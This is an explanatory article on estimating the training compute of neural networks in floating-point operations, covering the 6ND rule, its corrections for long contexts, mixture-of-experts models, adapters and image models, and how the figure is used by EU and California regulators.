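# Estimating the training compute of a large neural network in floating-point operations

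## What is being counted, and who needs the number?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image generators. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total is a rough measure of the effort behind a model. Researchers use it to decide how large a model to build, analysts to compare systems from different years, and officials in the European Union and California to decide which models their rules cover.

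### The network and its training

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes that loosely resemble neurons in a brain. Each node receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and sends the result on. The weights, along with a much smaller set of constants called biases, are the network's parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts their values, rather than programmers choosing them. Small language models have around a billion parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

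Language models process text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split about 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, roughly 1.4 per word. Other software would have split the same text differently, so a word count can't be used as a token count.

Training repeats two calculations. In the forward pass, tokens go through the layers and the model produces a prediction, usually of the next token. The training software compares this with the token that really came next and computes an error. In the backward pass it works from the last layer to the first and computes how each parameter should change to make the error smaller. Then it shifts all the parameters slightly, normally once for a large batch of tokens. (A model in everyday use runs only forward passes.)

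In their standard runs, Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens and updated the parameters 250,000 times. That comes to about 131 billion tokens, equivalent to nearly six complete passes, or epochs, through their training set. Each repeat takes as much compute as the first pass, so an estimate must be based on the number of tokens processed, which can be far more than the number in the dataset.

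Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most compute. The model is trained on an enormous body of text, images or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the result is called a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a scoring procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The score may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works.

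Bengio and colleagues class both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as post-training. They report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. An estimate that covers only pre-training can therefore miss compute that matters. They also note that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, which makes the total much harder to calculate.

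### A quantity and a speed

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the size. One FLOP is one operation on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The legal wording in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* also covers any "assignment", which would include storing a number without changing it. Engineers leave assignments out of their estimates and count multiplications and additions, which make up most of the computation.

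Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Multiplying that speed by time gives the number of operations. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting, calculates that Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI training, performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and chips run well below their peak in real training.

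By the usual convention, FLOPs with a small s means a number of operations and FLOPS with a capital S means operations per second, but writers don't always follow it. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, for example, uses "FLOPS" for the number of operations in a calculation. The word "compute" is almost as ambiguous, since people also use it for chips and their speed. The size of a figure often shows which meaning is intended. A figure near 10^15 is probably the speed of one chip, while 10^24 is a training total.

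Many papers give training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. Despite the speed in its name, this unit measures a total number of operations, just as a kilowatt-hour measures a total amount of energy. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second, for a whole day performs 10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Kaplan and colleagues use this conversion. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, rounds it to 10^20, which overstates the unit by about 16 per cent.

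### Why a multiply-add counts as two

Nearly all the arithmetic in a network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running sum. A modern chip can do both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, but this still counts as two FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so each token requires six multiply-adds, or 12 FLOP.

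Real layers do this with large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns gives M × N results, each the sum of K products. NVIDIA therefore counts 2 × M × N × K operations. (Adding K products takes only K − 1 additions, but the difference is negligible when K is in the thousands.) In one example from NVIDIA's guide, M, N and K are 8,192, 128 and 8,192, which gives about 17 billion operations.

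Chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations when they state the speed of their chips, and that is the best reason for everyone else to do the same. Some software counts it as one. The library fvcore has a tool that does this, and its documentation calls flop "not a well-defined concept". Flopscope's *flop counting model* also counts a multiply-add as one, so a matrix product comes to M × N × K operations. This is defensible because the chip executes one instruction, but the result is half the standard figure.

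This halving happens in practice. In a forum thread, *Questions about TorchVision MobileNet V2 GFLOPS in Pytorch website*, a user of the training software PyTorch asked why its website listed 0.3 billion operations for a small image model when the model's paper reported 300 million multiply-adds, which should be 0.6 billion operations. In another thread, *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter*, a user concluded that a counter was counting multiply-adds and doubled its output, which then matched the output of the counter in XLA, a different piece of machine-learning software. For a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same error would produce a report of 8 × 10^24 and wrongly put the model below a legal threshold.

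Doubling a counter's result does not always correct it. Epoch AI found that these tools can greatly overcount or undercount, and that some skip operations that have no counting rule.

### Two routes to the total

The operation-counting method multiplies the operations needed per token by the number of tokens processed. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the estimate requires the parameter count, the dataset size in tokens and the number of epochs. For less ordinary models, it also requires a description of the layers.

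The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed that training achieved. To find the peak speed, the estimator has to know the type of chip and the number format, because the same chip runs faster on numbers with fewer bits.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* documents how the group fills in its database of notable models. The group prefers to count operations where the details allow it, because estimating compute from hardware and training time usually requires an outsider to assume the utilisation. With either method, an operation on short, imprecise numbers counts the same as one on long, precise numbers, since neither Epoch AI nor the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), adjusts for precision.

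### Who asks for the number

A team planning to train a model needs to estimate the training compute before it starts. Its chips and its deadline limit how many operations it can run, and dividing the planned total by the cluster's speed gives the length of the run. For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about ten days on a cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s. Within its compute budget, the team has to choose between a larger model and more data.

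Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as compute rose. Their fits implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer in 2022, in work known as Chinchilla, after its model. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* recounts how they fixed several compute budgets, trained models of different sizes at each one and looked for the size with the lowest error. They found that the best size grows as compute raised to a power near 0.5, which means that ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. The comparison is valid only if every run at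 a given budget used the same number of operations, so a counting error can lead to a model of the wrong size.

Analysts want the number because it lets them compare very different systems on one scale. Epoch AI calls it one of the most important pieces of information in its dataset, and estimates it when developers have not reported it. Such figures also show how fast the field has grown. Bengio and colleagues found that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

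Regulators began using the figure later, to single out the models most likely to be capable, ideally before anyone has tested them. The European Commission argues that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also concedes that the number is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations", so that a developer cannot escape it by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

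| Threshold | Jurisdiction | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Union | Sign that a model is "general-purpose", if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 operations | California | A "frontier model" |

New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws as well, as John Bailey describes in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

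Regulators may need a forecast of training compute as well as a measurement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU rules require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The State of California has told its Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them, and whether anyone else could check.

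### Where the inputs are

Either method takes one line of simple arithmetic, but getting the inputs is harder. The training logs contain the number of tokens processed (including repeats), the hours run, the number of chips in use in each period, and the measurements engineers use to calculate utilisation. A lawyer or manager who has to sign the report will normally have none of this data to hand.

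Often another company holds the logs. A developer that fine-tunes someone else's base model can count the parameters in the file it downloaded, but the file does not normally record how many tokens the model processed in training or how long the chips ran. Only the original developer knows, and Bengio and colleagues find that companies disclose little about how they build most of the leading models, partly to protect trade secrets.

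The European Commission's guidelines illustrate the hardware method with an image generator whose published description gives 200,000 hours of chip time. The Commission had to assume a utilisation and chose 50 per cent, which gave about 10^23 FLOP, just over its own threshold for a general-purpose model. Epoch AI suggests 40 per cent for networks other than large language models. At that utilisation, the same hours come to 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which puts the model below the threshold.

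## How do parameters, tokens and passes combine into a total?

For an ordinary language model, the operation-counting method comes down to one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed, or C ≈ 6ND

Engineers call this the 6ND rule. The 6 comes from the arithmetic that training performs with each weight, and it can be derived from a single small matrix.

### The arithmetic for one small matrix

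Suppose the same layer, with three inputs, two outputs and six weights, receives the inputs 1, 2 and 3 for one token. The weights leading to the first output are 2, 1 and 1, and those leading to the second are 1, 3 and 4. In the forward pass, the first output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 and the second is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 19. Counting one multiplication and one addition per weight gives the same 12 FLOP as before.

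When the backward pass reaches this layer, the software has already computed each output's gradient, which is how much the error would change if that output rose slightly. Suppose the gradient is 2 for the first output and −1 for the second, so raising the first would increase the error and raising the second would reduce it.

The software needs a gradient for each weight to determine which way to shift it. A weight affects its output in proportion to the input it multiplies, so its gradient is that input times the output's gradient. This gives 2, 4 and 6 for the weights leading to the first output, and −1, −2 and −3 for the others. The software adds each product to that weight's running total for the batch of tokens. The six multiplications and six additions make another 12 FLOP.

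The backward pass also computes a gradient for each input, because the inputs came from the previous layer and their gradients are needed to adjust that layer's weights. Each input affects the error through both outputs, so its gradient is the sum of two terms. For the first input this is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and for the other two it is −1 and −2. Each of the six weights is again used in one multiplication and one addition, which adds 12 FLOP.

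| Calculation for one token | FLOP in this layer | FLOP per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: the outputs | 12 | 2 |
| Backward pass: gradients for the weights | 12 | 2 |
| Backward pass: gradients for the inputs | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 6 |

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same result for a matrix of any size. With P inputs, M outputs and T tokens, each of the three calculations takes 2 × T × P × M operations, for a total of 6 × T × P × M. The matrix has P × M weights, so the total is six operations per weight per token.

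### When the backward pass is not twice the forward pass

Each of the two calculations in the backward pass is as large as the forward pass, so the ratio of backward to forward operations is 2:1. The first layer is an exception. It has no layer before it, so the software can skip the gradients for its inputs, which makes its ratio 1:1. Epoch AI checked this by running small networks through an Nvidia profiler, a tool that counts operations. With large batches, a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer had a ratio near 1:1, and one with nearly all its weights in later layers had a ratio near 2:1. Epoch AI had to correct for some operations that the profiler miscounted, and does not rule out a mistake.

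Language models hardly benefit from the first-layer exception. They begin with a table that holds a row of numbers for each token. Training also adjusts this table, which requires gradients for the inputs of the first matrix.

The six operations don't include updating the weights. Epoch AI estimates that the update takes 2 FLOP per parameter with the simplest method and about 18 with Adam, which Kaplan and colleagues mostly used. Because the update happens only once per batch, it matters only when batches are tiny. For a batch of one token, Adam's update would take about three times as many FLOP as the passes. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard batch of 524,288 tokens, the passes take about 3.1 million FLOP per parameter, so the 18 for Adam are negligible.

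### From one matrix to a whole model

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has feed-forward matrices, which process every token separately, and attention matrices, which help the model draw on other tokens in the text. How To Scale Your Model counts three feed-forward and four attention matrices in a typical layer, and each of the seven takes six operations per weight per token. Adding up the layers gives 6ND.

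This total leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which have no weights of their own and require substantial compute only in long contexts. It also assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights to process every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them.

Kaplan and colleagues published the formula in 2020 as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of weight updates. It is still the usual method. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the "standard dense language model approximation" in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, and use it to compare language models they trained on chess games. Those models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and used 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP of pre-training compute. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also treats two operations per parameter for the forward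 pass and four for the backward pass as the standard estimate.

### The European Commission's examples

The European Commission gives the same formula in its guidelines, with P in place of N, and applies it to six language models that it does not name. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model C has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

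6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters as Model A, but training it took about 1.7 times as much compute because its developer used almost eleven times as many tokens. Of the two, only Model C exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the threshold the EU treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
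| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Among the six, the model with the most parameters has the lowest total. The Commission used these estimates, along with two it made from hardware records, to justify the threshold. It describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for models of about a billion parameters trained on large amounts of data.

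### Tokens processed, not tokens in the dataset

Model G's 10 trillion tokens came from a dataset of only 61 billion, which its developer passed through the model 164 times. The correct calculation includes every repeat:

6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (61 × 10^9) × 164 ≈ 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who takes D to mean the size of the dataset gets 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164. That figure would put the model at less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, when the model is above the threshold.

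The usual notation makes this mistake more likely. Kaplan and colleagues used D for the size of the dataset and calculated compute from B × S, which includes repeated passes over the data. Later writers shortened the formula to 6ND, but some still used D for the dataset size. For example, a guide to training costs by the research group EleutherAI gives the formula as 6PD and defines D as the dataset size. That is correct for a single epoch, so the error is easy to miss.

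The word "pass" can also cause confusion, because an epoch is a pass over the whole dataset, while a forward or backward pass processes one example or one batch. Epoch AI counts a forward and a backward pass together as one full pass, and calculates the number of full passes as epochs × examples. Multiplying that number by three times the operations in one forward pass gives the total. For a language model, the safest way to find D is to use the training log, multiplying tokens per batch by the number of updates for each period of constant batch size and adding the results. A developer who works from the datasets instead has to multiply the tokens in each dataset by its number of epochs before adding them up. For example, a trillion tokens of web text used once and 100 billion tokens of code used four times give D = 1.4 trillion.

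Every token that goes through the model counts toward the total, even if the model isn't learning to predict it. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their chess models, they scored only the answer tokens but counted the question tokens too. They also padded or cut every example to the same length and counted the padding. With about 33,000 puzzles of 3,072 tokens each and three epochs, D for that stage was roughly 300 million tokens.

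Model G's figures match those of Meena, a Google chatbot. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) report 164 epochs and about 10 trillion tokens, "including repeated ones". Each update took about a second and covered up to 4.2 million tokens, so 30 days of training comes to up to about 10.9 trillion tokens, close to the reported total. But they also report that the model reached its best test score after 738,000 updates. At the same batch size, that would be only 3.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. They don't explain the difference, and resolving it would require the training log.

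### Which parameters to count

N can also mean more than one thing, because some engineers leave out the embedding parameters. These are the numbers in two tables whose sizes depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, the list of all the tokens it can handle. At the input, the software looks up a row of numbers for each token in the first table. At the output, it multiplies the last layer's result by the second table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

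The lookup requires no arithmetic, and Epoch AI lists it as zero operations. Producing the scores is an ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes six operations per parameter per token in training. So an exact N includes the output table but not the input table. If a model uses one table for both, N should include it once.

Published parameter counts don't always follow this logic. Kaplan and colleagues left out both tables because they wanted a measure of size that predicted performance. When they included embeddings, performance seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but without embeddings, models of different depths fell on nearly the same curve. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, includes the operations for both tables, and the Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters.

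In a very small model, the choice of parameter count can change the estimate severalfold. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 34.1 million parameters, of which only 4.9 million lie outside its two tables of about 14.6 million each. The exact N, which includes one table, is therefore about 19.5 million, four times the count without embeddings and a little over half the full count. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists two counts for each of its models, which differ by the size of a single table. In one family, the larger count exceeds the smaller by 55 per cent for the smallest model (144 million against 93 million) but by only 8 per cent for the largest (2.85 billion against 2.64 billion).

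Whether embedding parameters are counted can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold, as the Commission's Model C shows. Its figures match Qwen3-0.6B, which Qwen says has 0.6 billion parameters, or 0.44 billion without embeddings. The larger figure is the right one, because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the model as using the same embedding table for input and output, and the output step multiplies by that table. This gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The smaller figure would give 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below it.

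In large models the difference almost disappears. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explain why. An embedding table grows in proportion to the width of the model, meaning the length of the row of numbers that represents each token. The matrices in each layer grow with the square of the width, and wider models usually have more layers too, so the rest of the model grows roughly with the cube. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to the Chinchilla models:

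total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings

By this formula, embeddings make up half of all parameters when N is about 10 million, 18 per cent at 100 million, 4.5 per cent at 1 billion and 0.2 per cent at 100 billion. The Chinchilla models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a larger vocabulary raises the share. The share is about 27 per cent in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with the 8 per cent the formula gives.

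Pearce and Song argue that leaving out embedding parameters explains much of the gap between two estimates of the exponent relating the best model size to compute, 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues and about 0.5 from the Chinchilla team. Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings and worked with small models, where embeddings are a larger share of the parameters. Starting from the Chinchilla results, Pearce and Song simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

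They recommend that researchers count all parameters from now on. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) likewise finds that leaving out embeddings causes a large, systematic error in the operation counts of smaller models. However, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that Kaplan's count, which leaves out embeddings, tracks performance more closely. It uses that count to track performance but adds a separate term for the output table when calculating compute. A developer can do the same, as long as any compute figure it reports includes the output table.

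## When is the 6ND rule wrong?

The 6ND rule works when each token passes once through every weight, training adjusts all of those weights, and the model does little other arithmetic. Many current models don't meet all of these conditions. The error ranges from a few per cent to a factor of thirty or more, but a developer can usually correct it with one or two more figures from the model's design.

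### Long contexts

The context is the text a model can use when it processes a token. In each layer, the model multiplies the token by its attention matrices to get three rows of numbers, called the query, key and value. The 6ND rule counts this step because the matrices consist of weights. The model then compares tokens with one another, which the rule doesn't count because this arithmetic uses no weights. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. After rescaling the score, it multiplies the other token's value by it and adds the result to a running sum. Computing the score and updating the sum each take one multiply-add (2 FLOP) per number in the row, so if the rows are as long as the model's width, each pair of tokens takes 4 × width FLOP per layer.

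Most language models let a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, a restriction known as causal masking. In a context of 4,096 tokens, the first token has one comparison and the last has 4,096, so the average is about half the context. The forward pass therefore takes 2 × context × width FLOP per token in each layer. Kaplan and colleagues use the same figure, though they don't explain it. The backward pass takes twice as much again, which gives a corrected formula:

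training compute ≈ 6ND + 6 × layers × context × width × D

In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, N is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the attention term by the parameter term then leaves a simple ratio:

attention term ÷ parameter term ≈ context ÷ (12 × width)

For example, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters, so 6N is about 39 billion FLOP per token. With a context of 4,096 tokens, attention adds 3.2 billion, or 8 per cent. With 131,072 tokens, it adds 103 billion, which makes the true total 3.7 times the 6ND estimate.

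| Context in tokens | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 33% | 8% | 2% |
| 32,768 | 267% | 67% | 17% |
| 131,072 | 1,067% | 267% | 67% |
| 1,048,576 | 8,533% | 2,133% | 533% |

*Attention term as a percentage of the parameter term*

Attention accounts for most of the compute at a context length of a million tokens, even in models with a trillion parameters, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*. The ratio supports this, since the parameter term would be larger only if the model's width exceeded 83,000.

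Kaplan and colleagues left the attention term out of their totals because they mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens. That was reasonable for their billion-parameter models, where the term would have added 2 per cent for a wide model with six layers and 11 per cent for a narrow one with 207. For one of their smallest models, with two layers and a width of 128, it would have added 67 per cent.

Some published formulas give an attention term twice as large. Epoch AI and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* both pair every token with the whole context, including the later tokens that causal masking hides. With their formulas, the 8 per cent in the example becomes 17, and the 267 becomes 533. The lower count is better for an ordinary language model because it leaves out comparisons the model can't use. However, some software computes every pair and then discards half of them, so a count of the operations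 the chip performed may match the higher figure.

The ratio also assumes that attention rows are as long as the model's width and that each feed-forward part has two matrices and is four times as wide as the model. For other designs, calculating the attention term directly from the number of layers and the length of the attention rows is safer. If tokens in some layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the window length replaces the context length in those layers.

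Developers often train on short contexts first and lengthen them near the end, so the calculation has to follow the stages. Suppose a model with a width of 4,096 processes 10 trillion tokens in contexts of 4,096 and then 200 billion in contexts of 131,072. The total is about 13 per cent above 6ND. Someone who applied the final context length to the whole run would get a total more than three times too high. What matters is the length of the sequences in training, which can be much shorter than the context a company advertises. (Long answers generated during reinforcement learning need the same correction.)

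### The Commission's test for a large model

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission offers the 6ND formula for "some dense large language models". Footnote 13 defines a model as "large" if it has "significantly" more parameters than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. The Commission intends this test to ensure that attention operations are negligible.

The test seems to come from Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites in the next footnote. But they compare one twelfth of the context length with the model's width, not with its number of parameters. In the example above, the width is 4,096 and the number of parameters is 6.4 billion. One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900, so the model fails Kaplan's test but passes the Commission's by a factor of almost 600,000. If its developer then used 6ND, the estimate would leave out nearly three-quarters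 of the operations.

Almost any language model passes the test as the Commission wrote it. The Commission's smallest example, Model C, has 600 million parameters, and its context would have to be 7.2 billion tokens long for one twelfth of it to equal that number.

The mistake remained in the guidelines when the final version was adopted in November 2025. In the Slovak text of that version, the European Commission's *Usmernenie k AI modelu na vseobecne ucely*, footnote 14 still compares parameters with one twelfth of the context and still refers to a footnote 16 that doesn't exist. The Commission did revise other parts of the same annex, including its total for Model G, which it changed from 1.5 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

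Replacing "parameters" with "width" would fix most of the problem, but the word "significantly" would still matter, because when the width is exactly one twelfth of the context, the attention and parameter terms are equal and 6ND gives only half the total. Kaplan and colleagues describe attention as a relatively small fraction for any width above that point, which understates its share in models just above it. The Commission asks for estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a model of standard design, 6ND stays within that margin up to a context of about 3.6 times the width, or roughly 14,700 tokens at a width of 4,096.

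### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of alternative feed-forward blocks, known as experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. N therefore has to be the number of active parameters:

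active parameters = shared parameters + experts used per layer × parameters per expert × number of expert layers

The shared parameters include the attention matrices and any others used for every token. Suppose a model has 2 billion shared parameters and 30 expert layers, each with 64 experts of 10 million parameters, and uses four experts per token in each layer. It has 21.2 billion parameters in total, but only 3.2 billion are active for each token. Using the total for N would make the estimate 6.6 times too high.

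The gap is wider in many large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* uses as its example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, a ratio of 18. In Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, the ratio is about 31. That model has about 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, and Moonshot AI pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the active parameters:

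6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all the parameters gives a very different result:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The correct figure is less than a third of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, while the wrong one is more than nine times that threshold. Attention and later training add to the correct figure, but they would have to add more than twice the pre-training compute to bring it to the threshold.

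A developer could easily make this mistake by following the Commission's formula without reading the sentence before it. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which is right for the dense models it has in mind.

Some estimates for mixture-of-experts models include a factor that doesn't belong in a count of operations. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the carbon emissions from training 5,227 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It uses active parameters but multiplies the result for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5, to account for the large amount of time they spend moving data between chips. In one comparison it cites, chips sustained 160 trillion operations per second on a dense model and 115 trillion on a mixture-of-experts model. A slower run uses more electricity, so the factor makes sense for emissions. But the delays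 add no arithmetic, and the factor would wrongly raise the Kimi K2 figure to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The router's scoring does add operations, but very few compared with the experts.

The shortcut for attention, context ÷ (12 × width), doesn't work for these models either, because their active parameter count doesn't follow from their width and number of layers. A developer should calculate the attention term separately and add it to the parameter term.

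### Frozen weights and adapters

A developer can fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training only an adapter, a small set of new weights. In LoRA, a common method, the adapter consists of two thin matrices added beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a typical pair might have 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many.

Freezing a weight usually saves only two of its six operations, the two that compute the weight's own gradient. The forward pass still uses the weight, which takes two. The remaining two compute gradients for the inputs to the frozen matrix. These are usually still needed because the error signal has to pass back through that matrix to reach adapters in earlier layers.

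| Weights | Forward pass | Weight gradients | Input gradients | FLOP per weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Frozen, with trained weights in earlier layers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Frozen, with no trained weights in earlier layers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If adapters run through the whole model, the formula becomes:

training compute ≈ (4 × frozen parameters + 6 × trained parameters) × D

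The smaller the adapter, the closer the total comes to 4ND. For example, training a 200-million-parameter adapter on a frozen 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP for a billion tokens. Full fine-tuning on the same tokens would take 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the adapter saves a third of the compute, though its main advantage is that it needs much less memory. Counting only the adapter's parameters would give 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of more than 200.

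The total can also fall below 4ND. If a developer trains only the last ten layers of a 40-layer model, the backward pass can stop when it reaches the 30 frozen layers. The frozen layers take two operations per weight per token and the last ten take six, so the average is three.

Wang and colleagues use a lower figure for adapters. They count each frozen weight as 0.2 to 0.5 of a trained one, a range they call empirical. At their usual six FLOP per trained weight per token, that gives 1.2 to 3 FLOP per frozen weight per token. The lower end can't be right as a count of operations, since the forward pass alone takes two. To get four FLOP, they would have to count a frozen weight as two-thirds of a trained one.

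For image and multimodal models, they leave out adapter training because they say it takes orders of magnitude less compute than pre-training or full fine-tuning. That is usually true of pre-training, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. But training an adapter takes about two-thirds as much compute as full fine-tuning on the same data.

### Images, diffusion and mixed inputs

For models that process images or other non-text data, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a token and how often the model uses each weight. Older image models rely on convolution, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Epoch AI describes a layer with 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 weights, or 2,000 weights in all, whose output has 200 × 200 positions. The layer uses each weight in 40,000 multiply-adds per image, so its forward pass takes 160 million FLOP. Multiplying 6 by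 the number of parameters and the number of images would underestimate the layer's training compute by a factor of 40,000.

Epoch AI's worked example mistakenly puts the forward pass of this layer at about 10^12 FLOP because it uses the image's dimensions a second time in place of the filter's. The formula in Epoch AI's table gives the correct figure of 160 million FLOP. The example also includes a second, larger component, and correcting the mistake lowers the total for the training run from 7.9 × 10^18 to about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP.

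Many newer image models use vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 patches, and the model normally adds one extra token for the picture as a whole. If D counts 197 tokens per picture, 6ND works about as well as it does for text. The higher count for attention applies to these models because a patch can usually draw on every other patch. Attention then adds context ÷ (6 × width) to the 6ND estimate, or about 4 per cent at a width of 768.

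Wang and colleagues take the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass of a vision transformer and multiply it by six. The six includes a factor of two for converting multiply-adds to FLOP, so the multiplier is three if the forward pass is already measured in FLOP. For CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, they add 10 per cent for the part that processes text. This is a rule of thumb, and a developer who knows the sizes of the image and text parts can calculate the compute for each.

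Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. But each time a model processes a picture in training, it is usually trained on only one randomly chosen noise level. Wang and colleagues' formula therefore multiplies the multiply-adds in one step by the number of pictures, the number of epochs and the same factor of six. Counting all the generation steps, perhaps 50, would make the estimate 50 times too high. Many diffusion models also use a frozen text encoder to process the prompt. It comes before all the trained weights, so it takes only two operations per weight per token.

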